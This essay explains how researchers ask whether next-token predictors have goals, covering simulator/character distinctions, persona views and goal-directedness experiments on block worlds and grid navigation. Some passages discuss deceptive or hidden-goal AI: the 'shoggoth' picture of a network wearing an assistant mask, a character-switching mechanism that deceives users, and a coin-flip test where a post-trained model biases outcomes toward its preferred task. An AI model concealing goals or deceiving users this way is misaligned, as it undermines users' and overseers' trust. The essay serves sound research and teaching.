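# How to tell whether a next-token predictor has goals

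## What a base model is and why its goals are in question

A base model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of existing text. Given the opening of a story, it writes a continuation, and a capable base model can write a character who pursues a goal for pages. Researchers disagree about what that shows. Perhaps only the character has the goal, just as a novelist can write about a poisoner without wanting anyone dead. Or perhaps the network that produces the text has goals too. This matters for predicting how AI chat assistants will behave, because companies make them by training base models further. If only the character has goals, then studying the character is mostly enough to predict an assistant's behavior.

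### Tokens, probabilities and log-loss

A base model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and the like. The text that someone gives it to continue is the prompt. From the prompt the network computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this conditional distribution as

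$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ are the tokens so far, $w_{n+1}$ is the next one, and the bar means "given". After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris", with scraps left over for "a", "not" and everything else.

The network outputs only this distribution. To produce text, a separate, simple procedure called sampling draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and feeds the longer sequence back into the network. These steps can be repeated indefinitely. Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to quite different texts on different runs, even though the network (the trained weights and the computation they perform) stays the same.

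Pretraining is the process that sets those weights. The network receives a vast body of text that people have already written and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The training procedure then looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty, the log-loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $N$ for the number of predictions. If the network gives the true next token a probability of 1, the loss for that prediction is 0. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 (using natural logarithms) and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in a direction that lowers the average loss.

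Average log-loss is lowest when a network's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose that in some kind of story an ambitious man betrays his friend 70 percent of the time and relents the other 30 percent. A network that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 to the two continuations has an average loss of 0.61, while one that puts 0.99 on betrayal averages 1.39, because its loss is very high whenever the man relents. The best predictor therefore reproduces the whole range of what people in such texts do, including the times they give up.

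The formula also has no term for the consequences of a prediction. During pretraining, nobody adds the network's guesses to the text. If the network predicts a betrayal where the human author wrote a reconciliation, the text still continues with the author's next word. So pretraining never scores the network on what its outputs cause. This fact about the training signal leaves open what internal machinery the weights acquired as the network learned to predict, but it is the main reason why it is harder to tell whether a base model has goals than whether a chess program trained to win does.

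### What post-training adds

A base model can already serve as a rough assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual method. The prompt is written as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the network continues the Assistant's lines. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with a prompt that contained fourteen earlier conversations in which the Assistant behaves helpfully. Such a prompt makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the network.

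In post-training, developers take dialogues in the same format and adjust the network's weights so that the Assistant's replies suit their preferences, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which human raters or another model score text sampled from the network. The argument of the last few paragraphs doesn't apply here, because this training selects for what the outputs achieve. Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behavior without earlier training. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from human games.

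How much post-training changes a model is unsettled. According to *The persona selection model*, pretraining teaches the network a distribution over characters, including many possible Assistants (kind, rude, manipulative), and each post-training dialogue then acts as evidence about which Assistant this one is. On that view, a post-trained model is a base model whose range of likely Assistants has narrowed. Consistent with this, when Marks and colleagues gave the post-trained Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the dialogue format, it wrote no poem but treated the words as a string inside a programming notebook and filled in the rest of the file, much as a base model might. The view fits less well with the finding that post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack, such as features related to refusing requests, although in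 one comparison the new features made up under 1 percent of the total. Marks and colleagues themselves think it too strong to say that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor.

Most published experiments test post-trained models, because those are the ones people use. If an experiment finds a goal in such a model, the goal may already have been in the base model, or post-training may have put it there, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the experiment alone.

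### Who wants the promotion?

Marks and colleagues illustrate what base models do with a short story. They supplied the beginning, and the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the network before Anthropic turned it into an assistant, completed it. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job at a firm named Nexus Corp. She does not know that David has been after the same job for months and sees it as the opportunity of his career. David puts his own interests ahead of his friend's and gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance.

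This is unremarkable as fiction, but as behavior it looks a lot like the pursuit of a goal. There is a desired outcome (the promotion), an obstacle (Linda), and an action well chosen to remove the obstacle while keeping up appearances. Because a base model helped write the passage, it is unclear who wants the promotion.

The obvious answer is David, and Marks and colleagues accept it. They think it sensible to speak of David's and Linda's beliefs, goals and values, but say that speaking of the network's own "may be fraught". Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, compares such characters to Hamlet, whose psychology people discuss although he never existed. But the network, not David, performs the computation that keeps the text coherent, so that the man who covets the job in one sentence undermines his rival in another. Marks and colleagues write that completing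 the story requires modelling what David, Linda and the story's implied author believe, intend and desire. If the network has to track David's ambition to write him, one may wonder how different that is from having the ambition.

A character's goal seems pretty far from being a goal of the network. David and Linda want the same job, and only one of them can get it. If a character's goal automatically became the network's, the network would hold two incompatible goals within a few lines. Random sampling raises another problem. Suppose a prompt stops just as David makes up his mind, and the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to continuations in which he protects himself and 0.2 to those in which he helps Linda. In about one run out of five, David will give up his chance at the job to help her. The network computes the same probabilities in every run, and the random draw determines what David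 does.

This doesn't prove that the network has no goals, but it does show that the claim "the model pursued a promotion" is incomplete until someone says what the goal belongs to. David and the network are two candidates. Views about what else might be behind a character range from nothing to a hidden agent with its own purposes.

### The simulator and its characters

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus offered the best-known way of separating a network from the characters it writes, by distinguishing a simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the network, considered as a rule for continuing any text. The simulacra are the people and things that appear when the rule runs. The distinction is modeled on physics. The same physical laws govern a fox's chase and a rabbit's escape, and nobody infers from the fox's desire to eat the rabbit that the laws want the rabbit eaten.

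Janus argues that the character's goal shouldn't be attributed to the network, because the network would just as readily write a character with the opposite goal. It will also write the character's failure if such stories tend to go that way. Villains in novels often fail through a late careless mistake, so a network trained on novels should give that failure a substantial probability. Pretraining supports the same conclusion, since it never rewards the network for an outcome that any character wants.

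This seems right about lasting goals. If the network's weights contained a general drive toward David's promotion, it ought to show up in texts that have nothing to do with David, and no one expects it to. The comparison with physics is less helpful for understanding a single run. The weights stay fixed during a run, just as the laws of physics do while the fox is hunting, but the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to prediction) are different for every prompt. The activations for the Linda story may well carry information about David's ambition, and the analogy cannot settle whether that information amounts to a goal.

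Shanahan and colleagues brought the distinction into the academic literature in a November 2023 *Nature* paper, crediting janus. They write about dialogue agents, meaning chatbots built on language models, but say that their focus is the base model. They propose describing a dialogue agent as playing a role, so that people can keep using everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" for the role without ascribing to the network human characteristics it lacks.

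Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to a performer in improvised theater rather than an actor with a script, who knows in advance whom he is playing. At any moment many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each new token makes some of them more likely and others less so. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that the network never settles on one character. They don't attribute a character's goals to the network because they see only a changing distribution over roles, with no player who has picked a role to serve an agenda. They write that the underlying simulator "has no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense", and they also deny that it has beliefs, preferences or goals. When users coax a chatbot into making threats, Shanahan and colleagues take this to show that the training text contained threatening people, not that the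 chatbot has revealed a true self.

Shanahan and colleagues' argument shows that fluent goal-seeking by a character is poor evidence of a goal in the network, because a network that only predicted text well would produce it anyway, but it doesn't show that the network has no goals. They report no experiment that looked for goals in a network and failed to find them, and they explicitly take no position on whether characters are represented inside the network. They describe their aim as developing a vocabulary that stays faithful to how the systems work. They also concede that the distinction between playing a role and having a goal starts to look "a little moot" once a system that merely plays a role can send real emails.

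### A working definition of a goal

Testing whether a network has goals requires some agreement on what counts as a goal, and there is no standard definition. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and give a rough account of agency: an agent prefers some futures to others, reasons about what its actions would lead to, and acts to get the futures it prefers. This is a reasonable description of a person with a plan, but it is too demanding as a starting point for testing a network, because whether a network has preferences or reasons at all is itself in dispute.

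A goal can be defined more simply as an outcome that a system's outputs are organized to bring about, even when circumstances change. This excludes outcomes that the outputs cause by accident. If David writes Linda a lukewarm reference, it hurts her chances equally whether he did it to get ahead of her or because he was tired, but only the first reference is aimed at an outcome. We can tell the two cases apart by what David does if Linda asks someone else for the reference, since an ambitious David finds another way to get ahead of her and a tired David does nothing.

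The definition is deliberately worded for "a system", because the answer can depend on which system is meant. David's outputs are his actions in the story, and his circumstances are the situations he faces there. The network's outputs are probabilities for tokens, and its circumstances include every prompt anyone might give it, most of which don't involve David. An outcome can therefore meet the definition for David but not for the network.

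Three kinds of test correspond to three ways of checking whether something meets the definition.

In a **behavioral test**, experimenters change the circumstances and check whether the system's outputs keep promoting the same outcome. They often set a task whose best solution they can calculate, then compare the system's behavior to that solution.

An **intentional-stance test** checks whether attributing a goal to the model predicts its outputs better than rival descriptions do, such as a description of the text's genre. The name comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used "intentional stance" to mean predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

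A **representational test** checks whether the network has an internal state that represents the outcome and steers the outputs toward it. Researchers search for this state with a probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from the network's activations. To check whether the state steers the outputs, they use an intervention, which means changing those activations and seeing whether the outputs change.

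Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons not to judge a system's goals by its behavior alone. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so its failure is little evidence of whether it was aiming at the outcome. A system with quite different goals may also behave as the experimenter hopes because doing so serves those goals. The researchers therefore combine a behavioral test with probes, in an experiment where a language model has to cross a grid to reach a goal square. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained model from OpenAI, and the prompt assigned it the task. The same methods would work on a base model, but any goal found in this one could have come from post-training, the prompt, or both.

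## Who or what might have the goal

In the grid experiment, the researchers wrote the goal into the prompt, but it is harder to say what had that goal. It could be the weights of GPT-OSS-20B, one attempt at one grid, or the character in the text who is trying to cross. The phrase "the model wants to reach the square" could refer to any of these. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper about machine consciousness, argues that anyone who attributes a mental state must say what has it, and that the word "it" isn't specific enough when a company runs many replicas of a network, restores saved copies and rebuilds old conversations on new hardware.

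A goal also has to last for a while, so anyone who claims that something has a goal needs to say what makes it the same thing over time. Otherwise, if the character David stops scheming halfway through a story, nobody can say whether one thing changed its goal or a different thing replaced it.

### Five candidates

The network is the easiest candidate to keep track of. It stays the same as long as its weights do, so a thousand servers with identical weights all run one network. Further training changes the weights, so a base model and the assistant trained from it are, strictly speaking, two networks with a shared history. If the network has a goal, it has that goal whatever the prompt is.

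A run begins when the network starts processing a prompt and ends when sampling stops. It counts as one thing because each new token depends on activations from the earlier ones. The same prompt can lead to different runs. If David protects himself in one continuation and helps Linda in another, those are two runs, even though their activations were identical until random sampling picked different tokens.

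A character stays the same for as long as the text treats him as the same person, with the same name, memories and aims. Characters don't correspond one-to-one with runs. The Linda story has two in a single run, while Sherlock Holmes appears in countless runs, and it is unclear whether those contain one Holmes or many. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use "persona" more strictly, for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that researchers can recognize in other contexts. They cite an experiment in which Lu and colleagues prompted three post-trained models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In one model, Gemma 2 27B, four of the thousands of possible directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles. The most important one ran from the usual assistant to fantastical characters, and Marks and colleagues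 report that it also exists in the corresponding base models. So a base model seems to have something like internal coordinates for types of character. These might help a researcher recognize a schemer across prompts, though David, who exists for only a few sentences, may never amount to a persona in the strict sense.

Behind the characters, a text has an implied author, the person a reader would infer from the writing as a whole. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), by Jacob Andreas, formalizes this idea. Each human writer has beliefs and desires, which give rise to an intention to communicate something. The training text comes from many such writers who contradict one another, so the network's predictions don't start out reflecting any one set of beliefs. But individual documents are mostly coherent, so a prompt narrows down what its hypothetical author believes, desires and intends,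 and a good continuation has to fit. The implied author stays the same as long as one set of beliefs, desires and intentions fits the text. The author of the Linda story might want readers to pity Linda, though David certainly doesn't want that.

Finally, the network may be one part of a larger program that stores memories in files and feeds them back into later prompts. Such a program can outlast any single run. It remains the same program from one day to the next mostly because of the files.

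### Chalmers on what we talk to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers works through a similar list for chatbots. He sets aside whether they really have minds and asks only about "quasi-desires". A system quasi-desires something if an observer can interpret its behavior as desiring it. Chalmers admits that a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map meets this low standard, in a passage quoted in the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). So his argument can at most establish which thing to credit with apparent goals, and it leaves open whether those goals are more than apparent.

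Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's criteria for identifying the thing we talk to when we use a language model. It should really process what users type and produce the replies. It should also last through the conversation, be coherent in what it seems to believe and want, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have (at least in the "quasi" sense), and be a single unified system.

On this basis Chalmers rejects the model, meaning the abstract function that the weights define. An abstract function need not exist anywhere in the world, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between contexts. He also rejects a particular piece of hardware, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. That suggests a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation,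 wherever the computing happens. But providers sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before it.

Chalmers's answer, the thread, suits a chat assistant better than a base model. In an ordinary chat, the network writes as only one character, so the thread and the character coincide. When a base model writes about Linda and David, one thread contains two people who want the same job. That thread lasts, but its goals aren't coherent, so it fails one of Chalmers's own requirements. Even with an assistant, the character can change while the thread continues. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* points out that a user can tell the assistant to play a villain, which immediately reverses its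 apparent beliefs, or to act as a Python interpreter, which leaves hardly any character to talk to.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin report his argument, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, which is too little to make a persisting mind. They reply that a network passes on much more than text, because it stores vectors at every layer for each token it processes, and later steps use those vectors. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. These figures depend on the network's architecture, so they should hold for the base model too.

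Some of the information passed along the links resembles an intention. When Claude, a post-trained model, wrote a rhyming line that ended in "rabbit", an internal feature for that word was active before the line began. If a different model had taken over partway through the line, it would have received the words so far but not the feature, and might have chosen another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different model probably means a different mind, and they consider the virtual instance a better candidate than the thread.

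An experimenter who tests for goals can avoid this dispute by using one network from start to finish, since the thread and the virtual instance are then the same. The question of how a character relates to the network is harder to avoid. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* reports a debate on Twitter in which Chalmers held that Claude doesn't role-play the assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection essay, asked what Claude is doing when it continues a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth. It sounds odd to say that the network realizes Kennedy, but if it merely plays Kennedy, perhaps it merely plays the assistant too. Characters like Kennedy are the ordinary case for a base model, because pretraining doesn't give any character the special position that post-training gives the assistant.

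*Fictionalism about Personas* sorts the possible answers into three groups. Realists think that the network has the character's mental states, simulationists think that it simulates the character, and fictionalists, whose position the paper defends, think that the character is a fiction the network generates. If realism is right, David's ambition is the network's own for as long as the run lasts. The paper objects that realism can't explain how training would produce such states. This objection is fair but not decisive, since the network may have to track David's ambition to write him.

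### A goal in a text file

When a language model is part of a larger program, it can be much clearer where the goal is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent is a program that calls a language model, OpenAI's post-trained gpt3.5-turbo. The program starts from a written description of the agent's occupation, relationships and goals. It records what the agent observes as plain sentences in a file called the memory stream, and has the model rate each memory's importance and draw general conclusions from the memories. Each day it has the model write a plan, which guides the agent's actions and which the model can revise as things happen.

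The description of one agent included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program fed this goal into its planning step along with a summary of important memories. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the agent then met every resident of the town, invited them all, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans. They argue that the sentence stating the goal in the agent's description is the best candidate for its desire, because of how the program uses that sentence. They also think that without the goal, little would unify the agent's many conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape.

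If someone deleted the sentence about the party, the network's weights would not change, but presumably there would be no party. If the sentence described a funeral instead, the same weights would help to plan a funeral. If the programmers swapped in another network of similar ability, the party should still go ahead. These are thought experiments, not reported results, but they follow from how the program works. They all imply that the goal is in the program. The other residents of Smallville had their own goals and ran on the same model.

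The network still has to work out that a person who wants a party should invite people to it. This ability to reason from a goal to suitable actions is in the weights, and the network applies it to whatever goal the file contains. A prompt can supply the goal for a base model in the same way. If the prompt states that a castaway longs for rescue, the network works out that the castaway would light signal fires. Competent planning under such a prompt shows that the network has this ability, but showing that it also has a goal requires further evidence.

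### Some goal or the same goal

Suppose that researchers try a base model on many prompts and find goal-seeking every time. They might conclude that under every prompt, something pursues some goal. Or they might conclude that there is some goal which something pursues under every prompt. These sound nearly alike in English, but they are different claims. Let $P(p, g)$ mean that under prompt $p$, something pursues goal $g$. With $\forall$ for "for every" and $\exists$ for "there is", the claims are

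$$\forall p\, \exists g\; P(p, g) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists g\, \forall p\; P(p, g)$$

The varying-goal claim (the formula on the left) allows a different goal for each prompt, while the constant-goal claim (the formula on the right) requires a single goal for all prompts. The constant-goal claim implies the varying-goal claim, but the reverse doesn't hold, just as every door in a hotel can have a key that opens it without one key opening every door.

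Three prompts can show the difference. One begins the story of David, who wants to become a vice-president. Another is the diary of a castaway who wants to get off an island. The third is a series of letters from a monk who wants no office and keeps refusing to become abbot.

| Prompt | Win high office | Leave the island | Avoid high office |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's story | yes | no | no |
| The castaway's diary | no | yes | no |
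| The monk's letters | no | no | yes |

Every row contains a "yes", so the varying-goal claim is true of these prompts. No column has a "yes" in all three rows, so the constant-goal claim is false, at least for the goals in the table. Looking for a more general goal behind all three, such as a drive for status, doesn't help either, because the monk wants the opposite of what David wants.

One could defend the constant-goal claim by proposing that the network always aims at the success of whichever character it is writing. Researchers could test this. If characters like David get the job in 40 percent of comparable human-written stories, a network that only predicts text should give David the job about 40 percent of the time, which is the rate pretraining pushes toward. A network that aims at its characters' success should give him the job more often.

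Even the varying-goal claim is too strong without a restriction. A base model will also continue a railway timetable or a table of melting points, and there is no character in either who wants anything. What the usual demonstrations support is that when a prompt sets up a character with a goal, the continuation often has the character pursue it. That fits a goal of the character, the run or the implied author. For evidence of a goal of the network, one would want something much closer to the constant-goal claim, and a thousand prompts with a thousand different goals wouldn't supply it. (Whether accurate prediction is itself a goal that the network pursues under every prompt is a separate dispute.)

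### From operating system to shoggoth

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an AI assistant's goals might come from. The views differ mainly in how much agency they attribute to the network apart from any character.

In the operating system view, the network runs characters much as a computer's operating system runs programs, and any goals in the text belong to the characters, not the network. In the strict version, post-training only changes what the network simulates. In a more relaxed version, post-training can also make small additions, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of everything the network writes, but these don't amount to new agency. Marks and colleagues remark that people typically view base models this way, as predicting probable continuations without any agency of their own.

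The view at the other extreme compares the network to a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the assistant to a mask it wears. On this view, the network has goals of its own, possibly very alien ones, and could drop the mask in unusual circumstances. This is a claim about post-trained models and implies little about base models, since the network could have become an agent during post-training. Marks and colleagues briefly mention a more extreme version in a footnote, in which even the base model is an agent that operates a predictive model for its own ends. This version is hard to refute from ordinary outputs, because an agent that had a use for accurate predictions would assign the same probabilities as a plain predictor. But its defenders would have to explain where the agent's goals came from, since pretraining scored the network only on its predictions.

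The router view falls in between, holding that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Marks and colleagues give an example with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to write Alice as a liar. Or it might write Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never gets the question, so the system deceives its users although neither character does. The goal of concealment would then belong to the mechanism that chooses the character. A base model also moves between characters as the prompt changes, but pretraining rewarded it only for choosing the one that fits the text, so on the router view it should have no goal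 of this kind.

The remaining views add something between the network and the assistant. On the actor view, another humanlike character plays the assistant, either faithfully or for purposes of his own. Marks and colleagues allow that even a base model might write such an actor. A base model can continue a novel about a con man who poses as a helpful clerk, and the clerk's lines then serve the con man's goal. But the con man is still a character, and he disappears when the prompt is removed.

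The author and narrative views explain the text by the story as a whole. In a story like *Breaking Bad*, a decent assistant might slowly become corrupt without ever planning to, because that is how such stories go. Any goal belongs to the implied author, or to nobody, since a plot can have a direction without anyone intending it. Marks and colleagues call it ambiguous whether this "narrative agency" is agency at all. These views apply most easily to base models, because base models continue stories. Experimenters who see text move steadily toward an outcome may mistakenly credit a character with a goal when the direction comes only from the plot.

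In one experiment on this question, Marks and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version. They wrote a user message that offers two tasks and uses a coin flip to choose between them. In one example, heads means calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just as the coin lands, and the network has to continue the user's text, not the assistant's. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, which also swapped the sides of the coin, it clearly favored whichever result led to the task the assistant prefers. The base model typically gave each side about 50 percent.

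This result counts against the view that the post-trained network is purely a predictor, because a fair coin is equally likely to pick either task. It is consistent with several other views. The network may have taken on the assistant's preferences as its own, as the shoggoth view would have it, or it may have learned to predict stories in which things go the assistant's way. The relaxed operating system view can also explain the result, as a leak of the assistant's traits into text that other people are supposed to be writing. The base model's even split is evidence that it lacked this preference, which post-training probably produced. The split is weaker evidence about other goals, because a base model with a quite different goal could also have split evenly between these tasks.

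## Testing for a goal under one prompt

The coin-flip experiment checked a base model for a particular preference that no prompt had given it. Testing for a goal that the prompt sets up is easier, because the experimenters know which outcome to look for. The simplest behavioral test is to look for that outcome under a single prompt.

### The procedure

Suppose the prompt is the castaway's diary. The experimenters first name the outcome precisely enough that anyone can tell whether it has happened. "The castaway is off the island" will do. "The castaway is better off" won't, since almost any ending could count. (How finely to describe an outcome is a hard problem in itself.)

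The character must have the same history, abilities and stated aim in every version of the prompt. If one version features a desperate sailor and another a contented hermit, different outputs may only reflect the differences between the characters.

The experimenters keep the character fixed and change the obstacles. For example, the firewood might be wet, or the ships might now pass on the far side of the island. If the outputs are aimed at rescue, the castaway should find another way to signal. If they repeat familiar scenes from castaway stories, he may keep lighting fires on the wrong beach. The experimenters also add something tempting but useless for rescue, such as a chest of gold. If the castaway hauls the gold up the beach while a ship sails past, the outputs are following stories about treasure rather than aiming to get him home.

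Scoring the outputs requires an optimal policy, a rule that gives the best action in every situation. Nobody can calculate one for a diary, so researchers mostly use small artificial worlds where the optimal policy can be calculated.

A system can have the goal and still score poorly because it lacks an ability or has a false belief, so the last step is to rule out both. The castaway may want to leave but be unable to build a raft, or he may signal to the north all day because he wrongly believes that the ships pass there.

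### Measuring ability first

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, handle incapacity by estimating what a model is able to do and then asking how much of that ability it uses. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{S_{\text{actual}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on the task, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from acting at random, and $S_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average score the model could get by making full use of its abilities. A model that makes full use of its abilities has a GD of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a GD of 0. A value above 1 means the experimenters misjudged the model's ability.

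For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. A random pair averages 16 cm and the best pair reaches 18 cm. If measuring errors would limit the model to an average of 17.5 cm at best, and its actual towers average 17 cm, its GD is (17 − 16) / (17.5 − 16), or 0.67. A model that was worse at measuring and could average only 17 cm at best would have a GD of 1 for the same towers.

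Everitt and colleagues use a text version of this block world with three to five blocks. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading contains random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. They give the model four main tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
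| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose the division and build it, despite random errors and distracting text | The same, plus building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All of the above |

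To estimate what a model could achieve on the information-gathering task, the researchers ask it to report the height of a single block and record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations, each time adding recorded errors to the blocks' true heights and building a tower from the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the larger task as in the small one.

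In March and April 2025, they tested eight post-trained models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. These two seemed to fall short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but by so little that it could be due to chance.

A common problem was that the models took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and went ahead without taking any more. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given specification, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

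The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a task where a tower of blocks collapses and the model can either rebuild it or give up. Encouragement had a modest effect. With "really go for it" in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better but still well below its capability.

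A model might also do worse on a larger task because the text gets longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The measure relies on models making a full effort on the small tasks. If a model doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The measure also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and a model that aims at brevity has a reason to stop measuring early. A low score may therefore mean that a second goal is competing with the stated one.

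### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B cross a grid, a task with a clear outcome and a shortest route that an algorithm can compute. The model received each grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and moved up, down, left or right one step at a time. The 300 grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side and ranged from open floors to mazes with a single route between any two points. The model attempted each grid ten times.

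The model could always see the whole grid. The researchers had tried hiding parts of it, but the model then doubled back needlessly and walked into dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes. The models may just have been bad at exploring, so it would have been hard to learn anything about goals from these failures.

With the whole grid visible, the share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent on open floors to 66.6 percent in the densest mazes. This pattern suggests limited ability more than a missing goal, because a system that wasn't aiming at the square would be unlikely to make only optimal moves across an open floor.

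The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the start and the goal, all of which left the difficulty the same. A model that had only learned a habit, such as heading for the bottom right corner, should do worse on some of the changed grids. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of the changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure, and the differences in accuracy were small.

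The model was worse at ignoring irrelevant objects. In one layout, it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It reached the goal in every run, so it could handle a step that was useful only as a means to the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward it. Another layout had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent on an identical grid without a key.

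Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the key has to come first. The key looks more like a distraction than a rival goal, because the model still reached the square in 98.9 percent of runs with a key and no door.

### Wrong moves and wrong maps

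A model that misreads the grid may make a bad move that would be good if its reading were correct. To find out how GPT-OSS-20B read the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations from just before it began to reason about a move. The probes used these activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell contained the goal, the agent (the marker that the model moves), a wall or open floor.

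A probe with one hidden layer classified around 70 percent of cells correctly, with a high of 75.7 percent on the 11-by-11 grids. A simpler linear probe classified only 39.1 percent correctly on those grids. The hidden-layer probe's map was coarse, often getting walls wrong and marking several neighboring cells as the goal. But even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the goal and the agent were off by less than two steps on average.

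The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. Of the model's moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4 percent in the densest mazes to 88.4 percent on grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

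The 57.9 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. If the goal is up and to the right on an open floor, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a random move is optimal half the time. A bigger problem is that more of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid (about 87 percent) than on the decoded map (82.5 percent). If the decoded map accurately recorded what the model believed, we would expect more of its moves to be optimal on the decoded map.

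Arghal and colleagues reply that the decoded map is too definite, because it places the goal in a single cell while the activations seem to indicate a region. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for the goal and the agent, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real grid. This explanation is reasonable, but part of the improvement may be automatic, because extra candidates give a move more ways to count as correct. False belief probably explains some of the errors, but the experiment doesn't establish how many.

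The activations also contained information about upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned, a second kind of probe predicted its next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. So the model seems to have had at least a rough plan beyond its next move. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but reduced the accuracy of the decoded map from 75 to 60 percent.

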